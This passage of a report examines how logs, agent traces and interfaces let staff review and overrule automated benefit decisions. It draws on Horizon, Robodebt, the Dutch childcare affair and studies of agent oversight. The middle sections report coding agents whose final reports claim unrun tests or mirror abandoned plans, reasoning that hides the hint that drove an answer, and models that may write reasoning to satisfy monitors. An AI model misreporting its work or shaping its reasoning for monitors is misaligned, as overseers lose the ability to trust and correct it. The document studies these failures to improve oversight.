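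Careful reading was a poor substitute for the outside log. Dai and colleagues gave 115 altered records and their originals to three AI models and to panels of human readers. One model detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. The human panels detected 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent. Another model detected 85 percent but also flagged 42 percent of the originals. The same models could usually identify from a record the software fault the agent had been asked to fix, so a record can be useful even to a reader who cannot check it.

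The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. The harness rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, yet the records looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

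An outside log of messages can also contain false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so both logs of the conversation showed a pass. Dai and colleagues caught the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, because the outside program had separately recorded how the test process ended. The last tool output of a run is harder to check, because the harness never sends it back to the model. All the experiments involved short programming tasks, and the 28-log test used a single harness, so the detection rates may not apply to an agent that handles benefit claims.

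The benefits office might not have to build a second log. The housing register can record each query it receives, the document store can record each file that someone opens, and the bank can record each payment. If the register has a query for a case and the file-preparing agent's trace doesn't show it, the trace is incomplete. A second record does put more personal data about applicants in more places. Zhao and colleagues recommend that it contain only the fields the decision rule needs.

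### Why courts distrust reasons given afterwards

An auditor can use a second log to confirm that a caseworker wrote "applicant could not prove her address" at 10:21, but not that this was why the caseworker refused the application. No other system recorded the caseworker's reason, so the auditor has to rely on how and when the caseworker wrote it down.

In administrative law, as Brandes recounts, American courts have long judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it. The Supreme Court restated the rule in 2020, limiting review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action". An agency may later expand on its original reasons but may not supply new ones. The Court argued that this makes agencies more accountable and spares people from having to challenge reasons that keep changing.

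Suppose the benefits office refuses an advance in June because the applicant moved twice. She proves in October that she moved only once, and the office replies that her identity document had also expired. The new reason may be correct, but the office looked for it after learning that the first was wrong. If it can keep doing this, she can never finish her challenge. A court also can't tell whether anyone considered the document in June.

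The EU's Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance. The distinction between giving reasons and being right matters when judging whether a log is true, because an accurate record of a bad reason is more useful to a reviewer than a good reason that someone thought of later.

Brandes concludes that whoever decides should make the record when issuing the decision, since a reader can't distinguish an accurate later record from a rationalisation. Brandes's software flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but a false timestamp would hide the delay. A hash chain helps rule that out. If the caseworker's reason is part of the third entry and the auditor has held the hash 59f2 since the evening of 25 June, the caseworker must have written the reason by then, though it could still be false.

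### What an agent reports about its own work

A language model can write out its reasons before it gives an answer, so those reasons would seem to pass the test of timing. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as the law expects of human decision-makers, but also calls current methods for obtaining their reasons often unreliable. The courts' rule concerns the grounds an agency relied on, so to apply it to a model, an office would need to know whether the written reasons influenced the output.

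The reports that agents write after a task are the easiest of their accounts to check, because an office can compare them with a log of actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, September 2026) made this comparison for 5,851 sessions in which software developers had used coding agents. On average, an agent's final report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. A model given only the report scored about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 at reconstructing which types of action the agent had taken.

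Reports have to omit some actions, because a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The reports were more worrying when agents had changed course. Agents abandoned about 28 percent of the steps in their stated plans. An agent's report tended to match its actions when it had followed its plan, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead.

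In the benefits office, the agent that prepares files might plan to search the housing register and read the tenancy agreement, then skip the agreement because the register seemed clear. If its summary followed the same pattern, it would list both sources as checked. A caseworker who trusted the summary would not open the agreement, the only document that shows a single move.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how often the reports are false. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model's judgements matched theirs in only 56 percent of cases, and it accepted far more of the agents' claims than they did, so they drew no conclusion from its figures. Some of the hand-checked claims were clearly unsupported, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had run no tests. Nearly 83 percent of the sessions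 came from a single product, and agents in other kinds of work may report differently. The study also assumes that the log of actions is accurate, which Dai and colleagues give some reason to doubt.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

To find out whether a model's reasoning reflects what drove its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C". If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that two models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned the hint only about 25 and 39 percent of the time. In one example, a model given a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4 wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation. Analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate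 value that would produce that answer.

Not everyone accepts that leaving out the hint makes an account unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that the written reasoning may simply be incomplete, because the model had limited room to write. What the model did write could still be true. This difference is important to a researcher, but it would matter less to an applicant if the omitted factor decided her case.

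A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy on some tasks than on others. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that the answer depends more on the written reasoning when the problem is harder and when the model was trained specifically to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests for this dependence by inserting errors into a model's reasoning. If the model ignores a wrong step and reaches the same answer, it was probably not relying on that step.

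This is a problem for the benefits office, because many of its individual judgements are easy for a large model. The model may be able to decide whether a letter proves an address without writing any reasoning, and such questions are where its written reasoning is most likely to have no effect on the answer. A model might also learn to write reasoning that satisfies whoever monitors it, which would make the text even weaker evidence.

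An office can check some of a model's stated reasons without knowing how the model works. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between answers, each with a short profile, and to explain why they had ruled one out. A typical reason was that a film's profile did not mention its director's death. In about 32 percent of cases where a model named a specific missing fact, the profile did contain that fact, so anyone who read the profile could see that the reason was false.

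For the other cases, Rastogi added the missing fact to the option's profile and asked again. If the model's stated reason was real, this should make it more likely to choose that option. One group of three models did so more often than when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, while a second group of three showed no clear effect. The irrelevant sentence also affected models' choices more when Rastogi added it to an option they had criticised than to one they had not mentioned, so a model may change its answer partly because someone has drawn attention to an option.

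The benefits office could run the same test when an agent recommends refusal for lack of proof of address. It would first check the file for proof, then add proof to a copy of the file and run the case again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was at most part of the real reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar test and suggests that developers use it in training.

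Better models may explain their decisions more accurately. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. But when the models were prompted with a rationale, their edits looked more like a human's choices and changed the decision less often. An office that refines its prompts until the explanations read well may therefore be making them less accurate.

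Developers disagree about whether to log a model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log it. Written reasoning can help an investigator work out where an agent went wrong, so an office has some reason to keep it, provided the log labels it as text the model produced and not as the reason for the decision.

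That reason has to come from the rule the office applied, the facts it used and the person who decided. Cobbe, in work that Brandes cites, notes that English law may need a way for officials to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. In the woman's case, the caseworker could point to her own note that the tenancy agreement showed one move, and to the document store's record that she opened the agreement at 10:09, twelve minutes before she decided.

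## What makes a log accessible to the staff who need it

The document store's record that the caseworker opened the tenancy agreement at 10:09 helps only if someone can get hold of it and make sense of it. An organisation can keep a complete and true log that its own staff can't use. Whether the right staff can get a record and understand it in time depends on five conditions:

1. They know the record exists.
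2. They may open it.
3. They can find the right entry.
4. They can understand the entry.
5. They get it while it still matters.

A log is accessible to a member of staff when all five conditions hold for that person, so the same log can be accessible to the internal auditor but not to the caseworker. Of the four tests of reviewability, only comprehensibility directly covers any of these conditions.

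The first condition isn't met at DWP, where employees who don't know that a model made a referral have no reason to ask what it recorded. *Policies and procedures*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers a related kind of record. It advises organisations to set out in writing how they keep an audit trail of the explanations they give people about AI-assisted decisions, and how to access and check it. A new caseworker could at least learn from such a procedure that a record exists.

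### Records the Post Office had to ask for

Horizon is the computer system that British post office branches use for sales and accounts. Although it is not AI, the dispute over it is one of the best-documented cases of a log that existed but was hard to use. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, found shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain. The Post Office held them responsible and blamed carelessness, fault or crime, while they blamed Horizon. The High Court judge Fraser (2019) notes in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that Fujitsu, the supplier, and not the Post Office, operated the system.

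Fujitsu also kept the audit trail. Patterson (2023) writes in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* that the contract required the trail to cover all transactions and events and to be impossible to alter or delete. The Post Office got extracts by sending Fujitsu an audit record query (ARQ).

Post Office staff did not always know the terms for requesting audit records. In *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)*, Simpson (2008), a security employee, was trying to find the contract. He did not know its reference number and had "drawn a blank" with Fujitsu, although requests were by then far above the volume in the original agreement.

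The papers filed with his email include terms that Fujitsu issued for approval in January 2003. The terms limited the Post Office to 330 requests a year across all its branches, or to 4,620 "query days", whichever it reached first. A query day was one day of one branch's records, and each request could cover at most 31 consecutive days. If every request had covered 31 days, the Post Office would have used up its yearly allowance after 149 requests.

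In 2004 the Post Office asked to raise the limit to 720 requests, at an extra cost of about £160,000 a year plus VAT, or about £410 for each request above 330. It said the existing limit did not meet the needs of its security team and its clients, the banks and other organisations whose services it sells. Its explanation did not mention subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls. Fujitsu accepted requests only from authorised Post Office staff, so a subpostmaster who wanted these records depended on the Post Office, which was also demanding the money.

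The limit on dates also made the right entry harder to find. Staff could search by branch, date and time, and sometimes by card number, but not by type of fault, so they had to know roughly when something had gone wrong. Branches balance their accounts over trading periods of four or five weeks, and a five-week period would have needed two requests.

Even someone with the right extract might not have been able to interpret it. Its ten fields included the user, time, product and value of each sale, but none recorded software faults. Fujitsu would also check its helpdesk records and fault logs to test whether an extract was sound, but for no more than 150 requests a year. The public inquiry later asked Fujitsu whether a postmaster could tell from the data if Horizon was working correctly. Patterson replied that Fujitsu could not confirm that the data was enough on its own.

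### When the entry arrives too late

The Post Office took Lee Castleton to court over the accounts of the Marine Drive branch, which he ran. In October and November 2005 a Post Office manager requested the branch's data for January to March 2004. Fujitsu copied the data onto a disc and sent it by post. By then the oldest entries were almost two years old. The manager asked Fujitsu to look through helpdesk calls for signs of a system fault only in the first of the two requests. Fujitsu's records of the process contain no sign that it could see how much of the data the Post Office then passed on to Castleton.

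The inquiry wanted to compare part of his spreadsheet, covering 2 February 2004, with the original log, but could no longer do so. Until January 2004 Fujitsu kept audit data for 18 months, and after that for seven years. Its archive now goes back only to about June 2007. A search found one old disc from the branch, but the data on it began on 12 March.

Some of the restrictions outlasted the scandal. Post Office's *Process of making ARQ request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from its lawyers, states that the contract still included 720 requests a year, two decades after the Post Office first asked for that number. Each further request cost £225, and the Post Office usually went over its allowance. Its staff could see the latest 12 months of data directly. For older data they typically waited two to six weeks, or up to two weeks for requests from the unit that handles compensation. By then Fujitsu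 had refunded some charges and agreed not to charge extra for requests connected with the main compensation scheme.

Paperwork caused delays too. The email chain *RQ BULK REQUEST* (Walton, Oldnall and Cutts, 2024) shows that in June 2024 Fujitsu refused to process requests until the Post Office completed a new form, which left the compensation team with ten requests outstanding. Fujitsu's *Audit Record Query (ARQ) Request Form* includes a question about whether the data is for an investigation of a postmaster or for action against one. After what had happened, Fujitsu had good reason to ask, but people seeking compensation had to wait while the two organisations settled how to fill in the form.

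Trusting Horizon's figures led to wrongful convictions. A Post Office board paper on the 2019 judgment lists among its key findings a "material risk" that bugs in Horizon could have caused shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* reports that about a year later, a court overturned the first six convictions based on Horizon data. Four months after that, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 more, and others have followed.

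The request system does not explain all of this. Fraser treated whether Fujitsu's charges had inhibited the Post Office as a sub-issue. More extracts would not always have helped, because some were wrong. According to The Independent, a subpostmaster noticed in March 2008 that transactions were missing. Fujitsu staff restored them remotely a month later, so the audit data for his appeal did not show they had been missing. A Fujitsu witness thought the error would very probably have stayed hidden if the subpostmaster had not produced his own report. Wider access would have given more people like him a chance to compare the log with what they knew.

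### A risk score without reasons

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a model to score applications and sent the riskiest to an official for a manual check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

The official knew there was a score, was allowed to see it, had the right file open and could still change the outcome, but she didn't understand the score. An official who doesn't know which facts raised a score can't check whether those facts are correct. She can only search the whole file for something suspicious, and a file that a computer has flagged as risky may look suspicious from the start.

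In the benefits office, the caseworker found the false second move because her screen showed the twelve values and their sources. If it had shown only "0.74, high risk", she might have asked the woman for payslips, bank statements and childcare bills, and never looked at the tenancy agreement.

A list of reasons would also have exposed a problem with the Dutch model. According to Amnesty, one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official who saw that listed could have questioned its use. The list would not have prevented the whole affair, because harsh repayment rules and decisions that officials made without the model ruined many parents.

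Horizon's extracts listed thousands of individual facts but didn't show whether the system had worked, whereas the Dutch officials got a conclusion without the facts. Staff need both the facts and the conclusion, and a way to move between them.

### Looking for errors in an agent's trace

An AI agent's trace combines these difficulties because it contains many facts along with the agent's own conclusions about them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how well people spot an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system whose agent browses the web and runs code while the screen shows its plan, its actions, summaries of those actions and screenshots. Participants could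 open all of this material, so the studies mainly tested whether they could find the right entry and understand it.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to put a pizza in an online basket, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve, not counting runs that failed technically or ran out of time.

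The aquarium errors were small and easy to miss. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them went on to reach the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items but the basket held two, and the participant believed the log. One person saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants found the trace repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Most of them expected to use an agent this way, doing other things and then coming back to it.

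For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked participants to judge the agent's finished answers. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps in order. The second, the citation summary, was a short text with links to screenshots. The third, the specification, was a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as which ticket type a family would buy. Participants could still read the full trace.

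| Summary | Correct judgements when the agent's answer was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have done worst because it showed a sensible series of steps but not how badly the agent had carried one of them out. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks, and the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People also took longest with the specification.

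The third study compared the ordinary trace view with a new interface built around the specification, where readers could click any requirement or assumption to see the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants used each interface to judge two right answers and two wrong ones, and were asked to spend about five minutes on each answer. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks. The counts in this table were calculated from their published percentages and averages.

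| | Ordinary trace view | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both interfaces. The two extra correct judgements with the new interface came from right answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary one. Participants worked faster with the new interface but were also more confident when they were wrong.

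Green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's trace, so it showed a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly claimed to meet it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves. This may have evened out the results, and a caseworker with twenty minutes for a file would rarely have time to do it.

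### Finding facts faster

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *AgentGUI*, with an easier kind of question. AgentGUI displays an agent run in several ways, including a feed of actions, a timeline, the commands the agent ran and a detailed debugging log. Eight participants answered questions about two runs, one in AgentGUI and one in an existing dashboard that contained the same categories of information. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. In one task an agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved the instructions for a model that answers medical questions.

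Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93 percent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, though one participant's score of 50 percent lowered the dashboard's average.

The researchers calculated how often chance would produce such a gap with eight people. If the interface made no difference, each person's two times could equally well have been the other way round. Keeping or swapping each pair of times gives 2⁸ = 256 possible arrangements, and the reported p-value of 0.023 means that six of them have a gap at least as large. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in these participants' times, but the test can't show that other people would benefit as much.

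The quiz had participants look things up, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and guided them to the relevant part of the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge whether an answer was right without knowing where an error might be. The tasks differed, so the two results don't conflict. A better layout seems to help staff find an entry they already know they want. There is much less evidence that it helps them notice an entry they had no reason to look for, such as the second spelling of a street name.

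### What 8 or 12 participants can show

Small studies are useful for finding out how something goes wrong. If an agent invents a ticket price for each of six people and three of them overlook it, the designer knows that the display can hide an invented price and can start fixing it without a larger sample.

They are poor at measuring how often it goes wrong or how much a new design helps. In the third study, the researchers divided each difference by the usual spread between scores. For accuracy, the result was 0.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The new interface could therefore have made people moderately worse or much better at judging answers, and a study this size is unlikely to show which. "No meaningful gain" means only that the researchers did not find one.

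The gain in speed when people caught an error is also uncertain, because its interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence among people who missed an error (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero. This second result should be reason enough for a designer to test for false confidence, but it is too imprecise to predict how much a new screen would cause.

None of the participants was a caseworker with a queue of families waiting for money. Technology workers probably read traces better than most office staff, but they had less at stake. The benefits office would learn more by running its own trial, hiding known errors in 50 old files and counting how many of the errors caseworkers found with each version of the screen.

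### Ways to shorten a long log

An office can't expect staff to read hundreds of lines for every case, so it has to give them a shorter version of the log. Each of the usual ways of shortening a log can introduce its own error.

| Method | What the reader gets | How it could mislead in the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Layered view | A short first screen, with the details a click away | The first screen shows only the flag and the score, and the caseworker never opens the twelve values |
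| Search by case | Every entry marked EA-2026-48213 | The housing register's change of 1 June has no case number, so it doesn't appear |
| Plain-language summary from a template | Ordinary sentences that software fills in from the log | "The applicant moved twice" omits that the figure came from an import |
| Summary by another AI system | A short account of a long trace | The summary leaves out the second spelling, or repeats a false claim that the agent read the tenancy agreement |

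A layered view is probably the safest of these, because it keeps the detail and changes only the order in which people see it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for an overview with the option to go deeper, and the ICO suggests layers as one format for explaining decisions to the public. But people may stop at the first layer. In the second study, some participants did not open all the screenshots behind a piece of evidence, even though they knew the agent might be wrong. The first screen should therefore show whatever is most likely to expose an error, including what the agent looked for and did not find. Participants particularly valued that information, which an ordinary list of actions tends to leave out.

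Caseworkers deal with one applicant at a time, so they can search the log by case. Their manager needs to search by reason or data source instead, in order to notice that 11 of this week's flags, for example, have the same cause. The office could also attach system-wide events to every case they affect, so that a search for an applicant's case would return any change to the housing register that affected it.

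A mistake in a template recurs every time the template is used, which makes it easier to find and correct. The office can test the wording on a few caseworkers and fix it once for everybody. The most important words to keep are those that limit a claim, such as "according to the import" or "not yet checked", but they are also the first words people cut when shortening a sentence.

Summaries by AI systems save the most reading, but their errors are the hardest to predict. When an agent reports on its own work, staff can't treat a thin report as a sign that something went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports from sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than other reports did. Reports were also about equally uninformative whether agents followed their plans or strayed from them.

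A second AI system is more independent, but it can be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's AI judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers had found unsupported.

AI reviewers seem to do better when they check for something definite. AgentGUI includes an AI manager that splits a task into checkable criteria, looks for evidence of each in the trace and the files, and sends the agent back to work if anything is missing. In a trial with 98 files from an invented patient's chart, one small model's completion rate rose from 44 to 78 percent after a single check. But the scoring program tested only whether the 15 required files existed, so the trial doesn't show whether the manager would have caught a file full of wrong figures.

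The office could use an AI summary in the same limited way, by asking for a list of every source the agent consulted and every value that differs between two sources, with each item linked to its line in the trace. A caseworker can check such a list in a minute or two. She would have less reason to check a fluent paragraph about the applicant's housing history, and checking it would take much longer.

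### One entry, two views

In this invented example, the log entry for the woman's case holds everything the caseworker and the auditor need, but not in a form that suits either of them. Software could produce a separate view for each of them from the same records.

| | Caseworker's view, before the decision | Auditor's view, seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Payment on hold for nine days because a fraud model flagged this application | EA-2026-48213: on hold 16 June, 09:14; paid in full 25 June, 10:21 |
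| The model | Score 0.74; the office holds anything above 0.70. About three in four flagged applicants have not committed fraud | Version 4.1, installed 9 March; score 0.74; threshold 0.70, with a link to the director's approval |
| The facts | Address changes: 2, according to the housing register import. Not yet checked. Eleven other values below | All twelve values exactly as the model received them, each with its source |
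| Where to check | Tenancy agreement, uploaded by the applicant | The document store's own record of who opened the agreement; hash 59f2, in the auditor's hands since 25 June |
| The human decision | You may pay or refuse. Give a reason | Caseworker 117: file opened 10:02, agreement opened 10:09. "Tenancy agreement shows one move, not two" |

The caseworker's view leaves out the model's version and the hash because neither would help her decide. Unlike the original entry, it includes the base rate, which shows her how little a flag proves, and a line about her authority, so she doesn't have to ask about it. The words "not yet checked" matter most because they draw her attention to the one false value without stating that it is false.

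The office should also number each version of the caseworker's screen and record that number in every entry, as it does with the model. Otherwise, if the office added the line about three in four applicants only in October, the auditor might assume that caseworkers had seen it in June.

Staff should be able to open both views on the day the case arrives. If the twelve values sit on the provider's server and take three weeks to retrieve, even a well-designed screen will have a blank where the address count should be. The office can avoid this with a contract that requires the provider to return the values with the score, without a quota or a charge for each request. It has the most power to insist on this before it signs. The office should decide separately who else can open the woman's file, because each additional reader sees her private affairs.

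## What staff need in order to intervene

The caseworker's screen can tell her that nobody has checked the address count and that she may pay or refuse. She still has to do something about it. Whether a member of staff can put a wrong decision right depends on four requirements:

1. Noticing: she realises that this case needs more attention than the others.
2. Judgement: she works out correctly whether the decision is wrong.
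3. Authority: she may change it, and the change takes effect.
4. Time: she can do all this before the effect becomes irreversible.

Any one of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. One caseworker may clear thirty files in a morning without checking the address count. Another may check it but believe the housing register over the applicant. A third may reach the right answer but need a signature from a manager who is on leave. A fourth may get the signature a day after the applicant has lost her flat.

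A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly divides the oversight of AI agents into knowledge of the system, observation of its actions, control over it and timely intervention. Judgement is a separate requirement in the list above because well-informed people with a full view of a case still often misjudge it.

### Robodebt

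Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, used automation without machine learning to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The software would average her income to A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when she had none.

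A compliance officer who had her payslips could see the mistake immediately. But the department had largely stopped asking employers for payslips and left former claimants to find their own, sometimes years later.

A royal commission found in 2023 that many people had understood the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers and wrote to the head of the department in early 2017. From that year, members of the appeals tribunal also set aside debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the department kept using it for everyone else. The government conceded only in November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. A judge of that court later put the unlawful debts at more than A$1.7 billion,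 claimed from more than 400,000 people.

Taylor had noticed the fault and judged it correctly, but had no authority to change the rule. The tribunal had authority only over the case in front of it, and the people who could have changed the rule kept it.

The benefits office could have the same gap on a smaller scale. Its caseworker may pay the woman whose move the import counted twice, but that won't help the next applicant unless somebody has to answer the caseworker's note about the import. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* advises organisations to set up escalation paths as well as override procedures. An escalation path needs a named person who can change the rule, and a deadline for their reply.

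### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider either builds these measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

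- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the supervising authority.

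Together the articles address noticing, judgement and authority fairly directly, but they cover time less fully. A stop button helps only someone who is watching at the right moment, and neither article limits how many files a caseworker has to clear in a day. An authority could perhaps treat an impossible caseload as a lack of "support". The articles also don't require the office to show that its overseers catch errors.

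The duty on automation bias is also weak. A provider could comply by putting a warning in the manual, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

A log can help an office show that oversight was possible. Janssen regards a well-structured record as some evidence that the office met its oversight duties, but holds that keeping one does not fulfil them, because the record may be false or the overseer incompetent.

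### Checks that could not have found the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied noticing and judgement among people who were free to change whatever they liked. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some described approving an agent's work, or repeatedly asking it to fix a problem, while thinking only about whether the final result worked. Several realised this only after a visible failure, such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

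In the main study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a defect that the automatic checks exposed. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read, edit and test the code before moving on.

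Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome. The table shows where the other 43 attempts stopped. Its last column gives an example of what each failure could look like in one of the tasks, where the agent's code for a billing system ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

| How far the participant got | Attempts | Example from the billing task |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 | Saw it pass and moved on |
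| Checked in general terms | 23 | Reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to "check" the code |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 | Tried a cancelled charge |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Tried a charge with an equal refund, and accepted a balance that should have been zero |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Rewrote the refund rule incorrectly |

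In the 34 attempts covered by the first three rows, participants never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Most had done some checking, and a log would have recorded their tests and questions to the agent, much as the benefits office's log might record that a caseworker opened every document.

Participants' confidence wasn't a reliable sign of a missed defect either. In 79 percent of the missed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent on a task was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of the difference may be time spent on the repair.

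Skill in the work seemed to help. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that the benefits office should have people who know tenancy agreements check them, even if they have hardly used the agent.

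A visible failure made people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive because the second group had only six people.

Participants also improved between the two halves of the session, from 28 to 51 percent, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. More of their checks addressed the requirements in the second half, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

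The rates themselves won't carry over to other work. Participants fixed one planted defect 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent of the time, and some said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

### Discriminatory advice with the reasons on show

People may also leave a bad recommendation alone even when their screen shows the objectionable reason for it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

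The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how well the applicants had done. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

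Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with advice from a fair model, a generic model or neither. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. In the published example, there are two plus signs for being male and two minus signs for being female. The researchers also warned people who used a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

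The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent the generic models' discrimination. They followed 55 percent of the advice, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Someone choosing between the two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so the professionals were hardly following it blindly. But knowing that a model discriminated did not make people follow it less.

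The fair models reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the power to override let them act on this preference. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

These professionals had the information and the authority, but part of what they lacked may have been a reason to object. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic models predicted this more accurately (92 percent against 85 percent in banking), so refusing the discriminatory advice could have reduced their pay. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when these conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override.

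The benefits office can supply that guidance. If its rules forbid refusing a claim solely because of a recent move, a caseworker who sees "address changes: 2" at the top of the list doesn't have to decide for herself whether the address changes alone justify refusal.

### Stepping in before an agent has finished

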